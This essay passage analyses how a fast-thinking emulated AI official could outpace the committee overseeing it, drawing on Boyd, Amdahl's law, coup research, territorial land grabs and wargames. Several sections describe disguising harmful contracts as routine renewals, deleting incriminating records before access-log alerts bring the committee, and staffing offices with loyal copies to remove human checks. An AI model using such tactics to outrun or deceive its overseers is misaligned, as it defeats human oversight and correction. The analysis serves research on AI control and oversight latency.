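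The official's advantage is therefore greatest where it already has the information it needs, as it does for much office work. Drafting a contract, finding a gap in a rule or transferring an asset to a new body mostly requires documents that the agency already holds.

### Twenty-two decisions behind

We can put a number on the control gap. Let D be the age of the overseers' information in calendar time, and d the subjective time the official needs for each decision. The number of further decisions it has taken since the one they are reading about is

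n = kD/d.

Suppose the official runs at k = 90 and spends one subjective day, or sixteen calendar minutes, on each decision. The committee is reading a report that is six hours old. Since the report, the official has made 22 more decisions and is halfway through another. If the members need six more hours to meet and issue an order, the official will have made 45 decisions since the report by the time the order arrives.

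The table gives the number of completed decisions for reports of three ages, assuming that nothing outside the agency holds the official up.

| Speed-up factor (k) | Report 10 minutes old | Report 6 hours old | Report 1 week old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| 90 | 0 | 22 | 630 |

The harm from the delay depends on how the decisions are connected. Suppose the first one transfers a public service to a private operator, and the next 22 move the staff, records and leases to match. The committee has to undo all 23 to restore the service. In the earlier example, reversing a bad contract had an expected benefit of 12 when the chance of success was 0.8. If each decision costs 1 to undo, and the later ones do no harm in themselves, full reversal costs 23 and the committee should leave the transfer alone. Reversal stops being worthwhile once the official has completed twelve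 further decisions, which takes three hours and twelve minutes. At k = 5 they would take more than two days.

Suppose the 22 later decisions are grants to unrelated museums. If nothing else has made the transfer harder to reverse, the committee can cancel it for a cost of 1 and leave the museums their money. The transfer is the decision the committee cares about, and being 22 decisions behind makes no difference to it.

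Most real cases would fall between the two. If each later decision had a one in ten chance of depending on the first, the committee would expect to undo about three decisions, including the first, and reversal would still be well worth doing. Even if the decisions were independent, someone would still have to find the ones that need cancelling. At fifteen minutes each, reading a week's 630 decisions would take about 158 hours.

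Delay can also make a correction wrong. The committee might order the bank to stop paying a supplier, unaware that the official replaced that supplier four hours ago and that the payments now go to the firm running the payroll. A general suspension is cruder but safer when the information is old, because it prevents new decisions while the members find out what has happened.

### What carries over to the official

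Compressing one's own time is the part of Boyd's theory that transfers most easily. It follows arithmetically from k and doesn't depend on whether organisations run in loops or on how well Boyd read military history. An official that completes a chain of dependent decisions in three hours has beaten a committee that needs six, even if every member understands exactly what the official did.

Stretching the opponent's time is much less certain. In Boyd's scheme, ambiguity turns into panic when it comes with menace, and committee members are in no physical danger. Unlike a disoriented pilot, they can also suspend the official first and work out what it was doing afterwards. Richards warns that methods meant to bewilder an enemy can backfire where someone else decides the outcome, as customers do in business and voters in politics, and here the committee decides it. A milder form of the effect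 is plausible, since members who receive 22 linked contracts may well adjourn to read them, which would lengthen T by however long they took.

An official that wanted to finish before the committee could respond would usually have a reason to avoid causing confusion. Oversight latency includes the time before anyone notices, so a baffling act could prompt the committee to meet sooner. Boyd borrowed the idea of doing what an opponent expects while preparing something else from the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu. An official might apply it by making each contract look like an ordinary renewal. The committee might not look at a set of apparent renewals until the following Monday, whereas an alarming order on Monday afternoon could bring the members together by that evening.

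## What a fast mind could accomplish in a day: calculations and thought experiments

How much an official at k = 90 can finish before an evening meeting depends on how much of the job is thinking. Popular accounts of fast minds tend to cover only the thinking. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours".

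Bostrom's figure is a little too high. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like an hour and a quarter at k = 10,000 and forty seconds at k = 90. At either speed, the emulation sees well in advance that the cup will break, but it can't catch the cup unless it controls something that moves fast enough. Similarly, the thesis takes an afternoon only if it needs no experiments, interviews or comments from a supervisor.

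### What speed costs, and who would buy it

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes emulations are cheap and uses standard economics and physics to work out what would follow. He estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. The brain uses a huge number of slow parts operating at once, so electronic hardware could run much faster before reaching its own limits.

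Hanson's estimate is far more optimistic than the sceptical essay's ceiling of k = 5, largely because he expects machines specialised for emulation. If he is right, the main obstacle to reaching k = 90 is cost.

A government could run ninety emulations at human speed for the price of one official at k = 90. Hanson thinks the better choice depends on the job. Slow emulations can each do fewer tasks and do them better, while a fast one can coordinate more tasks. He therefore expects managers to run fast and each supervise more people. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are now, partly because a ruler could run faster than everyone else. A government that bought speed for these reasons would give most of it to the officials with the most authority.

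Speed also makes a mind harder to read. If a committee member hesitates for two seconds before answering, an official at k = 90 has three minutes to consider what the hesitation meant and to prepare a reply. The member hears only the finished reply, because any doubts or changes of mind pass too quickly to notice. The official could slow down for the conversation, but the members would have to trust that it wasn't speeding up between sentences.

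Even so, Hanson doubts that fast thinking by itself would add much to economic growth. His emulation economy doubles every few weeks largely because factories can make new workers as quickly as other equipment. To emulations running at k = 1,000, a delivery across town would seem very slow.

### A year in a locked room

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by the writer Gwern, isolates fast thinking from almost everything else by imagining a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. The door opens once a day, and a year passes for the people inside between openings, so k = 365. Gwern finds surprisingly few useful things anyone could do with such a room.

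The occupants have only what they brought with them. A researcher whose hard drive fails in the first week must wait a year for a replacement, and a question that one email could settle also goes unanswered for a year. Nobody outside can tell the group that its approach is wrong, so it may waste months on it. The occupants also age normally. Someone could come out after a few weeks of outside time with a dozen doctorates, but would have spent the best years of their life in confinement.

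A room where a year passes during one day outside would be most useful in a winner-take-all race. A hedge fund might pay millions to give its analysts a year's head start on its competitors. But some of the work would still have to happen outside. If Google sent in its Android programmers, they would come back the next day with a year's worth of improvements, which other people would still have to test, review and send to customers.

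Gwern then lists four differences between the room's occupants and an emulation:

- An emulation can communicate. At k = 365, a web page that loads in one second takes more than six minutes, which is tedious but much better than waiting a year. Meanwhile the emulation can do something else or slow itself down.
- It uses the outside world's power stations and chip factories, so it doesn't have to bring its own supplies.
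- It has options that no human has, such as copying itself.
- It doesn't age, so a decade of study doesn't use up its best years.

Gwern suggests that people who dismiss a fast mind as a "brain in a box" may be picturing something like the sealed room.

An emulated official would avoid most of the room's drawbacks because it would have a network connection and would be in a race with its committee, but secrecy would bring some of them back. While hiding a plan, the official can't ask the supplier whether the terms are workable or have a colleague check its reading of the law. If it misreads a clause on the first subjective day, it may build three months of drafting on the mistake before anyone else sees it.

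### The part that does not speed up

Amdahl's law gives the time that fast thinking can save. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking when an ordinary person does it. Speeding up the thinking by a factor of k shrinks that share to f/k, while the remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before. The whole project therefore speeds up by

S = 1/((1 − f) + f/k).

However large k becomes, S can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

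If a project takes 60 days at human speed and 80% of that time is thinking, an official at k = 90 would cut the 48 days of thought to about 13 hours. The other steps would still take 12 days, so the project would take about 12.5 days. If 99% of the time is thinking, the project would take about 1.3 days.

| Share of thinking (f) | k = 5 | k = 90 | Unlimited k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 days | 30.3 days | 30 days |
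| 80% | 21.6 days | 12.5 days | 12 days |
| 99% | 12.5 days | 1.3 days | 14 hours |
| 100% | 12 days | 16 hours | no time |

An official at k = 5 finishes the 99% project as quickly as one at k = 90 finishes the 80% project. Once k is large, removing one slow step can save more time than any further increase in speed.

The same arithmetic applies to Bostrom's afternoon thesis if the research needs laboratory work. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) models a three-year biomedical project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of thinking and 12 of laboratory work. Making the thinking 100 times faster only shortens the project to about 12 months. If robots also do the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project still takes 3.6 months, because three of those months are biological processes,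 such as cell growth, that nobody can speed up. Their share of the project rises from 8% to 83%.

Calculations like these are useful for ruling out scenarios. For an official at k = 90 to finish a 60-day project within a week, at least 89% of the project must be thinking. Finishing within six hours is impossible, because the project would take 16 hours even if all of it were thinking. But whether the official could finish within a week depends entirely on f, which would vary by agency and project, and the calculation doesn't cover whether the official would want to try.

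The simple formula also assumes that steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, cautions that a real project's length depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before, and on when people are available. Suppose the 12 slow days in the 80% project are four approvals of three days each. If the official can request all four at once, the project takes about 3.5 days instead of 12.5, and it may be over before the next Monday meeting. If an approver is on holiday, the project takes longer than the formula suggests.

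Some steps are slow only because papers sit in a queue. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a finding that peer review of a scientific article took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. Reading 90 times faster would save less than six hours, while an official with the authority to waive the review could save all 17 weeks. Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight senior researchers. Nearly all of them thought a 100-fold speed-up too optimistic for generating hypotheses, but about half found it plausible for ethics approval and for preparing manuscripts. The sample is very small, and the researchers were judging AI tools rather than emulations. Still, their answers suggest that paperwork, which is most of what an agency produces, may be easier to speed up than research.

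The official can also work on other projects while it waits. The 12 slow days in the 80% project give it 1,080 subjective days, enough to do the thinking for 22 more projects of the same size. This doesn't make any of the projects finish much faster, but it leaves the committee with 23 of them to deal with.

### Which acts are mostly thinking

Sandberg also points out in his paper on time compression that a fast mind may have slow actuators. An actuator is whatever turns a command into a change in the world, such as a motor, a valve or an arm. For an official, the actuators are mostly other people and their computer systems. When several parties have to act together, they can move only as fast as the slowest one, so a contract that needs the supplier's signature can't be complete before the supplier has read it.

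The table below sorts an official's acts by what has to happen outside its mind. The times are rough guesses for ordinary conditions.

| Act | What has to happen outside | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Order to staff | Someone reads it and obeys | Minutes to hours |
| Payment | A bank checks and settles it | Seconds to a few days |
| Appointment | The person accepts and takes up the post | Hours for existing staff, weeks for a new recruit |
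| Deletion of data | A computer runs the command | Seconds to hours, longer if someone else holds a backup |
| Publication | A server makes the file available and readers copy it | Minutes |
| Troop movement | Vehicles, fuel and people travel | Hours to weeks |
| Persuasion | People listen, discuss and change their minds | Days to years |
| Construction | Builders obtain materials and put them together | Months to years |

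The first five can all fit within the six hours the committee needs to convene, but the official's speed matters only when one of them also takes a lot of thought.

Suppose the official wants to delete the records that would reveal an improper payment, which are somewhere among 5,000 files. The agency's access log alerts the committee as soon as the official opens the first file. At two minutes a file, an ordinary official needs about 167 hours, or three weeks of eight-hour days with no days off, and the committee will stop the search on the first day. An official at k = 90 that works eight hours in each subjective day finishes the search in just over five and a half hours and can order the deletion while the committee members are still arriving.

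Destroying something usually takes less time than making it, so the committee may need longer to repair damage than the official took to cause it. The official can delete a set of survey results in a few seconds, while collecting them again could take a year. But if the official signs a construction contract, which takes a minute, the committee still has months to stop the builders.

### Replacing slow colleagues

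Much of the outside time in office work is other people's thinking. If the official could replace those people with equally fast copies of itself, their share of the work would speed up too. The earlier project had 48 days of the official's own thinking and 12 days of other steps. If nine of those 12 days are colleagues reading and drafting, and copies do that work at k = 90, the project takes about 3.6 days instead of 12.5.

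Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how copies of one emulation could staff a whole government. Someone saves the emulation's state, tests copies of it in staged situations until its loyalties are clear, and then uses the saved state to fill the bureaucracy, army and police force. Each copy works for a short time before a fresh copy from the saved state replaces it, so its opinions don't have time to drift. Shulman points out that such a government could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The method depends on copies accepting deletion, which he thinks some people would do for a cause or because they regard a near-identical copy as a continuation of themselves.

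The same technique removes fatigue. An organisation could save an emulation at its most alert, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. In the calculations so far, the official has worked eight hours in every 24 subjective hours. If rested copies took turns around the clock, the 60 days of pure thinking would take five hours and twenty minutes instead of 16 hours, and would finish just ahead of the emergency meeting. Handovers would reduce that small margin, because each new copy has to learn what the last one did. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) contains a similar calculation for AI systems that never rest. At ten times human speed, such a system does 30 working days of thinking in one calendar day.

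Copies are only a partial substitute for speed. Ninety copies at k = 1 could read the 5,000 files as quickly as one official at k = 90 by dividing them up. They would do much worse with a chain of contracts in which each depends on the last. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person at ten times normal speed would finish ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed would finish only a bit sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, applies Amdahl's law to the same problem. Extra AI agents help with routine subtasks, but a person still has to think through whatever is new, one step after another. The paper also cites Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late project increases the communication it needs. A team of ninety has 4,005 pairs of members who might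 need to talk to each other.

A team of fast copies would combine both advantages, but by Hanson's estimate, ten copies at k = 90 cost as much to run as 900 emulations at human speed. If each copy needs 20,000 chips for memory alone, the figure in the sceptical essay, the official would need 200,000 chips, and buying or renting that many is slow and hard to hide.

Hanson doubts that uniform staff would work as well as Shulman expects. He argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that people with identical values can still coordinate badly, and that copies of one general-purpose mind will be worse at each job than a specialist. If the copies learn specialised skills, there may be no way to merge what they learn back into a single template. He thinks contracts and property rights would provide most of the same benefits. His objection is strongest against whole civilisations run by one mind, and he accepts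 that shared values help somewhat in small groups. The objection applies less to an agency, which is fairly small and where a copy of the official could approve the official's payments without being an excellent accountant.

### When nobody else has to agree

Human colleagues also slow an official down by refusing orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in the Forethought report that even dictators have always needed soldiers to obey them and civil servants to carry out their policies, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. Advanced AI could remove this check by replacing those people with systems loyal to a single leader.

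Their coup leader is a human with obedient machines that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design. The staff in Shulman's scenario need only ordinary human ability, and they are loyal because they share the saved emulation's motives. In both cases the leader no longer has to persuade anyone, which was one of the slowest acts in the table. This would help a slow leader too, since a finance officer who never objects is as useful at k = 1 as at k = 90.

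Without human staff, the committee also loses early warning. The first person to notice a strange payment is often the clerk who has to process it. If the clerk is a copy of the official, the committee may learn nothing until an auditor goes through the accounts.

Persuasion can also be quick when many people rely on one source of advice. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses. They use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and "is a fait accompli", then take the key buildings without serious opposition. Forethought's report notes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, provided the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

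These scenarios show which obstacles a leader would have to remove and in what order. They are much weaker evidence of how often anyone would succeed. The report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but all of them depended on human supporters, so they can't be used to estimate how often coups without such supporters would succeed. An estimate for the emulated official would also have to include how likely the copied person is to want to escape oversight, and how likely others are to let copies fill the posts around the official.

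Two of the three dangers in the report, openly loyal AI staff and AI with secret loyalties, arise only after institutions have put AI systems into important positions. That normally takes a series of human decisions, although Forethought warns that a war or other crisis could rush them. The official in the agency already has the power to hire staff. If a copy counts as an ordinary appointment under the rules, the official could fill the finance office with copies on a Monday afternoon, but if it counts as a large purchase of computing, the committee might have to approve it first.

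## What the record of territorial seizures shows

States have seized pieces of each other's territory more than a hundred times since the First World War. In most of these cases the loser had to choose, like the committee, between accepting a completed act and taking on the burden of reversing it. Dan Altman has assembled the main datasets.

### Counting land grabs

In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) sorts territorial gains by how states pursued them. Attempts to conquer an entire state, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, count as brute force. Land that a state hands over under threat, as Czechoslovakia did with the Sudetenland in 1938, counts as coercion. Attempts to take a small part of a state are land grabs, which he treats as faits accomplis. This coding uses the size of the target as a proxy for the taker's intentions, so Altman would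 still code a state that seized one border district as having carried out a fait accompli, even if it was ready to fight a full war over the district.

Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, found 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 publicly declared threats that persuaded a state to give up territory. These counts compare ways of gaining land, not success rates. They exclude threats that failed and include land grabs even if the owner later recovered the territory.

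His later figures cover different periods and categories:

| What Altman counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Land grabs that seized territory | 1918–2016 | 112 |
| Public threats that obtained territory | 1918–2016 | 13 |
| Seizures of islands | 1918–2018 | 36 |
| Attempts to take part of a state | 1945–2020 | 66 |
| Attempts to conquer an entire state | 1945–2020 | 4 |
| All attempts at conquest | 1918–2024 | 175 |

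The two counts that start in 1945 come from Altman's War on the Rocks article on China's seizure of land in Ladakh, on its disputed border with India. His 2026 book *Taking Territory* is based on the 175 attempts. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book argues that many wars since 1945 began with a fait accompli whose planners misjudged the response.

### Small places with few defenders

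Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied a large area. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, finds that states now more often seize a small area first and then try to avoid a war. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman disagrees with scholars who credit a norm against conquest with making it rare, partly because these small seizures haven't declined. He thinks states have become more reluctant to risk war but still take land when they expect no one to fight for it.

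Land grabs also tend to occur where ownership is unclear. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. The nearest equivalent in the agency is the pair of linked £900,000 contracts, each below the £1 million limit. The record offers much less support for a scenario in which the official takes over the whole agency, because that looks more like the four attempts to conquer entire states.

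States risk war to seize small pieces of land, and Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the land's material or ethnic value largely fails to explain why. More often, they suggest, the people responsible want to be seen seizing it. Military officers take small pieces of disputed land to win promotion or political office, especially where the army has a lot of political power. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a thesis, finds that unrest at home makes land grabs more likely.

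If an official has motives like these, the committee can't judge the danger from the value of the asset. An ambitious official might sign a worthless contract to show the staff who is in charge. The official would want people to notice, so the act would be easier to detect, but reducing what the official could gain from the contract would do less to deter it.

### Florida, 1810–1819

The United States took Florida from Spain over nine years, mostly with rebels, adventurers and frontier militias. Maass sets out the sequence in *Salami Tactics*:

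- **1810:** President James Madison sends one agent to encourage a revolt in West Florida. Rebels seize the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge in September, and Madison annexes the district a month later.
- **1812:** Another agent gathers 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who take Amelia Island. When Britain protests, Madison disavows the agent, but he also tells the governor of Georgia not to make the rebels give the land back.
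- **1813:** American forces take Mobile, which surrenders without a fight.
- **1817:** Two groups of foreign adventurers occupy Amelia Island in turn. President James Monroe sends troops to remove them, and cites the disorder as proof that Spain has lost control.
- **1818:** General Andrew Jackson enters Florida with more than 1,000 men to fight the Seminoles and captures every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. Monroe claims that Jackson exceeded his orders, while Secretary of State John Quincy Adams uses the captures to put pressure on Spain.
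- **1819:** Spain cedes Florida in a treaty that also fixes its border with the United States as far as the Pacific.

Spain had months or years to respond to each loss. It accepted the losses because Florida was not worth a war. Rebels were already winning in South America, and Adams threatened to recognise their new republics. Spain hoped for help from the other European powers, but in October 1818 they agreed not to give it military aid. In the acceptance rule, C was very high, and p fell as Spain lost its forts. A Spanish government that thought ninety times faster would probably have reached the same conclusion sooner.

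Spain also wanted the treaty because a firm border seemed to limit its future losses, but American leaders expected to break the agreement eventually. Six years after signing it, Adams, by then president, told his envoy in newly independent Mexico to ask about moving the border.

### Crimea, 2014

Russia moved much faster in Crimea. Soldiers without insignia seized the regional parliament on 27 February 2014, and Russia signed a treaty of annexation nineteen days later. Ukraine's president had fled only days before the soldiers appeared, so a new government was still taking office.

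Of the three cases, Crimea comes closest to preclusion, since an established Ukrainian government might have reinforced its bases or ordered its troops to resist. But nineteen days was enough time for governments to hold many emergency meetings, and for years afterwards neither Ukraine nor any NATO country sent an army to retake the peninsula. Maass again attributes this mostly to how dangerous and difficult a military response would have been. Russia had nuclear weapons and a strengthened conventional army, faced fairly weak local opposition, and offered legal justifications for the seizure.

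Russia was punished for seizing land. Maass thinks diplomatic and economic sanctions were close to certain, and that Russia's leaders went ahead because they expected to keep the land anyway.

### The Falklands, 1982

Of the 36 island seizures that Altman counts, only Argentina's occupation of the Falkland Islands led to a war. *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交* (Ōnishi 大西, 2023), a study of responses to faits accomplis published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes how Argentina's limited plan grew into one its planners couldn't abandon.

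Argentina's military government originally meant to expel the small British garrison from the Falkland Islands, withdraw its own troops and hand the islands to an international administration while it negotiated over sovereignty. When the troops landed on 2 April 1982, the public was so enthusiastic that the head of the government declared Argentina would never leave. The government had made no plans to defend the islands, because it didn't expect Britain to fight for somewhere so remote. American officials repeatedly warned that Britain was preparing to attack and that Argentina would lose, but the government didn't believe them.

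British troops began landing in force on 21 May, 49 days after Argentina had taken the islands in about a day, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. Argentina lost despite its head start because Britain was willing to do what retaking the islands required, and Argentina hadn't made retaking them impossible.

### Demanding it back

A state can respond to a seizure by accepting it, reversing it by force, or threatening to attack unless the taker withdraws. To find out how often such threats work, Ōnishi searched a dataset of military threats for cases after 1945 in which one state had completed a change, apparently meant to keep it, and then received a demand to undo it. The search covered all kinds of change, including the nationalisation of the Suez Canal. Unlike Altman, Ōnishi counts the conquest of Kuwait as a fait accompli, using a definition that doesn't depend on how much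 force the taker used.

Ten cases qualified, and the threat succeeded in one of them, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. Across the whole dataset, military threats succeeded about 41% of the time, or 33% after 1945. Ten cases are too few to be sure of the difference, because even if the true success rate were one in three, a sample of ten would contain at most one success about 10% of the time.

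All nine failed threats led to fighting. In six of these cases, the state that had made the threat later restored the earlier situation by force, sometimes long afterwards. For example, Saudi Arabia occupied the Buraimi oasis, on the border of Oman and Abu Dhabi, in 1952, and Britain retook it in 1955. Counting Cuba, seven of the ten cases ended in reversal. Losers did far better here than in Altman's island seizures, but this sample includes only losers who cared enough to threaten an attack.

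Ōnishi gives three reasons why the threats failed. In five cases, the taker didn't believe the other side would use force. In seven, it thought it could win or at least hold out if fighting started. In the Suez and Falklands cases, the success of the seizure had also made retreat politically impossible. In every failure, the taker held at least one of the first two beliefs, and several takers had formed theirs before they acted.

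This suggests a selection effect. States that expect a strong response usually don't seize territory, so those that do tend to be optimistic about the response and hard to deter with threats. Nasser thought even the final British and French ultimatum over Suez was a bluff, and was astonished when they attacked.

A committee that orders the official to cancel its own contract could run into the same problem. An official that signed because it expected the members to give in may treat the order as a bluff too, and use the extra time to consolidate its position. The committee would do better to instruct the bank or the supplier directly, which is equivalent to taking the land back but doesn't require a war.

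### How much did speed matter?

Surprise is common in land grabs, and those who carry them out think about timing. Before nationalising the Suez Canal, Nasser judged that Britain was most likely to attack immediately afterwards, and that an attack would become less likely as world opinion moved towards Egypt. British forces in the Mediterranean weren't ready to intervene at once. He was counting on a slow response, much as the emulated official would, and the attack came about three months later. Egypt kept the canal only because American and Soviet pressure stopped the operation.

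Other opportunities depend on the owner being absent. Several countries keep small outposts in the Spratly Islands, and Altman warns that China could occupy islands there when bad weather has forced the garrisons to leave. An emulated official could similarly sign a contract while the committee is on holiday, without needing to think quickly.

Altman's counts don't show how many seizures succeeded because the owner was too late. For that we would need to know when each owner could first have responded, how much harder reversal had become by then, and whether the owner would have fought if it had been ready on the first day. The outcomes suggest, though, that lateness was rarely decisive by itself. Most owners of seized islands never went to war, even though they had years to prepare. We'd expect that if they were unwilling to do what reversal required, so it points to acquiescence more than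 preclusion.

Because takers choose their targets, one war in 36 island seizures does not mean that an owner has only a 3% chance of fighting. Suppose half the owners of 100 islands would fight, and takers can tell which ones with 90% accuracy. If they seize only the islands that look safe, they will take 45 whose owners accept the loss and five whose owners fight. Only 10% of the seizures lead to war, even though half of all the owners would have fought. Likewise, a committee that has let several small contracts stand may be firmer than its record suggests, if the official has avoided the ones it would have cancelled.

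Mistakes in this kind of selection can do great harm. Nuclear powers have fought each other directly twice, China and the Soviet Union over Zhenbao Island in 1969 and India and Pakistan in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, and Altman uses both to show why faits accomplis matter. A faster mind might not make fewer such mistakes. Argentina had weeks of American warnings and Nasser had reports of fleets gathering, and both explained the evidence away. An official at k = 90 would have more time to reconsider, but could also spend it building further plans on the same misjudgement.

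A state that loses territory can also respond with a fait accompli of its own. If China seized only the largest of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, Altman suggests that Japan might occupy the smaller ones still vacant. Similarly, a committee that can't recover the money in a signed contract could still freeze the rest of the budget.

The biggest difference between these cases and the agency is that the leaders on both sides thought at normal human speed (k = 1). The taker got a head start from distance and secret preparation, but once the owner found out, both sides had the same number of hours to plan. Each government had 49 days between the Argentine landing and the British one. An official at k = 90 would have had twelve subjective years in that time, although its ships and concrete would have moved no faster than Argentina's.

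## Wargames and experiments on rapid action and delayed response

Historical records of land grabs rarely show when the owner could first have fought back. In a wargame the organisers set that time, which makes it easier to tell whether a defender was late or unwilling.

### Sixty hours to the Baltic capitals

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, ran a series of games about a Russian invasion of Estonia and Latvia between summer 2014 and spring 2015. *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) reports the results. The players were RAND analysts and staff from the American armed forces and a NATO command. They moved battalions and air squadrons across a map marked in ten-kilometre hexagons, and the outcome of each fight came from tables based partly on separate modelling. In the scenario, Russia aimed to divide the alliance by seizing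 the territory before NATO could respond.

In the wargames, NATO had about a week's warning and used it to fly in light infantry and aircraft. Russian forces still reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both between 36 and 60 hours after the fighting began. They had 22 battalions against NATO's 12, seven of which were lightly equipped Estonian and Latvian units, and NATO had no battle tanks in the field. The Russian players could pin NATO's infantry down or drive around it. NATO aircraft did considerable damage, but without heavy ground forces to slow the advance, they didn't have enough time to stop it.

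The tanks that might have helped were too far away. The equipment for the nearest American armoured battalion was in storage in Germany, and Shlapak and Johnson thought its crews would probably need at least a week to ten days to fly in, collect it and reach the battle. A week's warning plus 60 hours is nine and a half days, so the battalion might have arrived just as the capitals fell. Armoured units from the United States would have needed several weeks.

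Shlapak and Johnson then set out three options for NATO, all of them bad:

- **Counterattack.** This would take a long build-up and many lives. Russia could meanwhile annex the territory, as it had Crimea, and treat any attempt to free it as an invasion of Russia.
- **Threaten nuclear retaliation.** Moscow might not believe that the United States would risk New York for Riga.
- **Concede, at least for a time.** At best this would mean a new cold war, and at worst the collapse of NATO.

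The conquest is a case of preclusion, because NATO couldn't have stopped it however determined it was. Whether Russia kept the territory would depend on acquiescence, since a determined alliance could still try to take it back. The games provide much better evidence about the conquest than about whether Russia would keep the territory, because no game included nuclear use and the three options come from Shlapak and Johnson's analysis of what NATO's leaders would face rather than from the games.

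RAND also gamed a defence with six or seven brigades, at least three of them heavily armoured and all in place when the fighting started. This force seemed able to prevent the quick defeat. It couldn't defend the region indefinitely, but it could slow the advance until reinforcements arrived. Shlapak and Johnson put the running costs of three additional armoured brigades and their supporting units at about $2.7 billion a year.

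Speed of thought did not affect the outcome, because the clock in a tabletop game stops while the players think. A NATO commander running at k = 90 would have lost just as quickly. The outside processing time, E, was already shorter than T, as it is for the agency's irrevocable payment.

Critics mostly objected to the scenario. *In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) lists three complaints: that Russia had no reason to attack a NATO member, that stronger defences might provoke the war they were meant to prevent, and that small "salami-slicing" incursions were the harder problem. The first two don't challenge the 60-hour result, because they concern whether Russia would attack and what NATO should do about it. The third matters more here, because a game about a full invasion can't show how NATO would respond to the loss of one border village. This complaint also resembles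 Kofman's objection that planners were studying a quick war and calling it a fait accompli.

The result also depends on the organisers' assumptions. For example, they kept Polish forces at home to defend Poland, so the defence relied more on units from further away. More recently, planners have considered what happens if a quick victory doesn't end the conflict. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a scenario in which Russia moves into a Baltic state, starts to lose the war, and uses nuclear weapons on a limited scale to avoid defeat.

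### Machines that outran their own commanders

A later RAND project led by Yuna Wong used a game to explore whether decisions at machine speed would make a conflict escalate at machine speed. In the scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China dominates its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all four have AI and autonomous weapons.

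*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Both sides had such systems, so the important difference in speed was between the machines and the people responsible for them. The game is therefore a closer parallel to the agency than the Baltic invasion is, because the committee is also responsible for an official that acts faster than it can.

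The players also used their machines' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Handing control to a machine makes it harder for anyone to back down, so opponents may take the threat more seriously. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. A government might use an emulated official in the same way. During a dispute with a contractor, ministers could waive the requirement for committee approval to show that they were serious, and the committee would lose its chance to object to anything else the official did in the meantime.

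Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. An emulated official should read such signals as well as its original did. But if a minister took an hour to draft a conciliatory message, an official at k = 90 would experience almost four days before it arrived.

One game can show that a chain of events is possible, and perhaps reveal a danger its designers hadn't expected, but it can't establish how likely that danger is. Separating the effect of speed from that of the scenario or the particular players would take further games with slower machines. Wong and colleagues call their work exploratory and recommend more games.

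### The argument over tripwires

By 2021 NATO had stationed a battalion in each Baltic state. Some observers regarded these troops as a tripwire, too weak to stop an invasion but likely to bring the rest of the alliance into the war.

The idea comes from Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He asked what the 12,000 Allied soldiers in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it hard for their governments to stay out of the fighting, because inaction would damage the governments' reputations and the public would want revenge.

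Altman's case for tripwires fits the small, ungarrisoned places in his counts. If even a few soldiers are present, the attacker must kill or capture someone and risk the war it was trying to avoid.

In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast doubt that soldiers' deaths commit a government to fight. The United States withdrew from Beirut after losing troops there in 1983, and from Mogadishu after losses in 1993. In autumn 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, yet President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. Reiter and Poast also argue that an attacker who expects a response may strike anyway, hoping to win quickly and be in a strong defensive position before reinforcements come.

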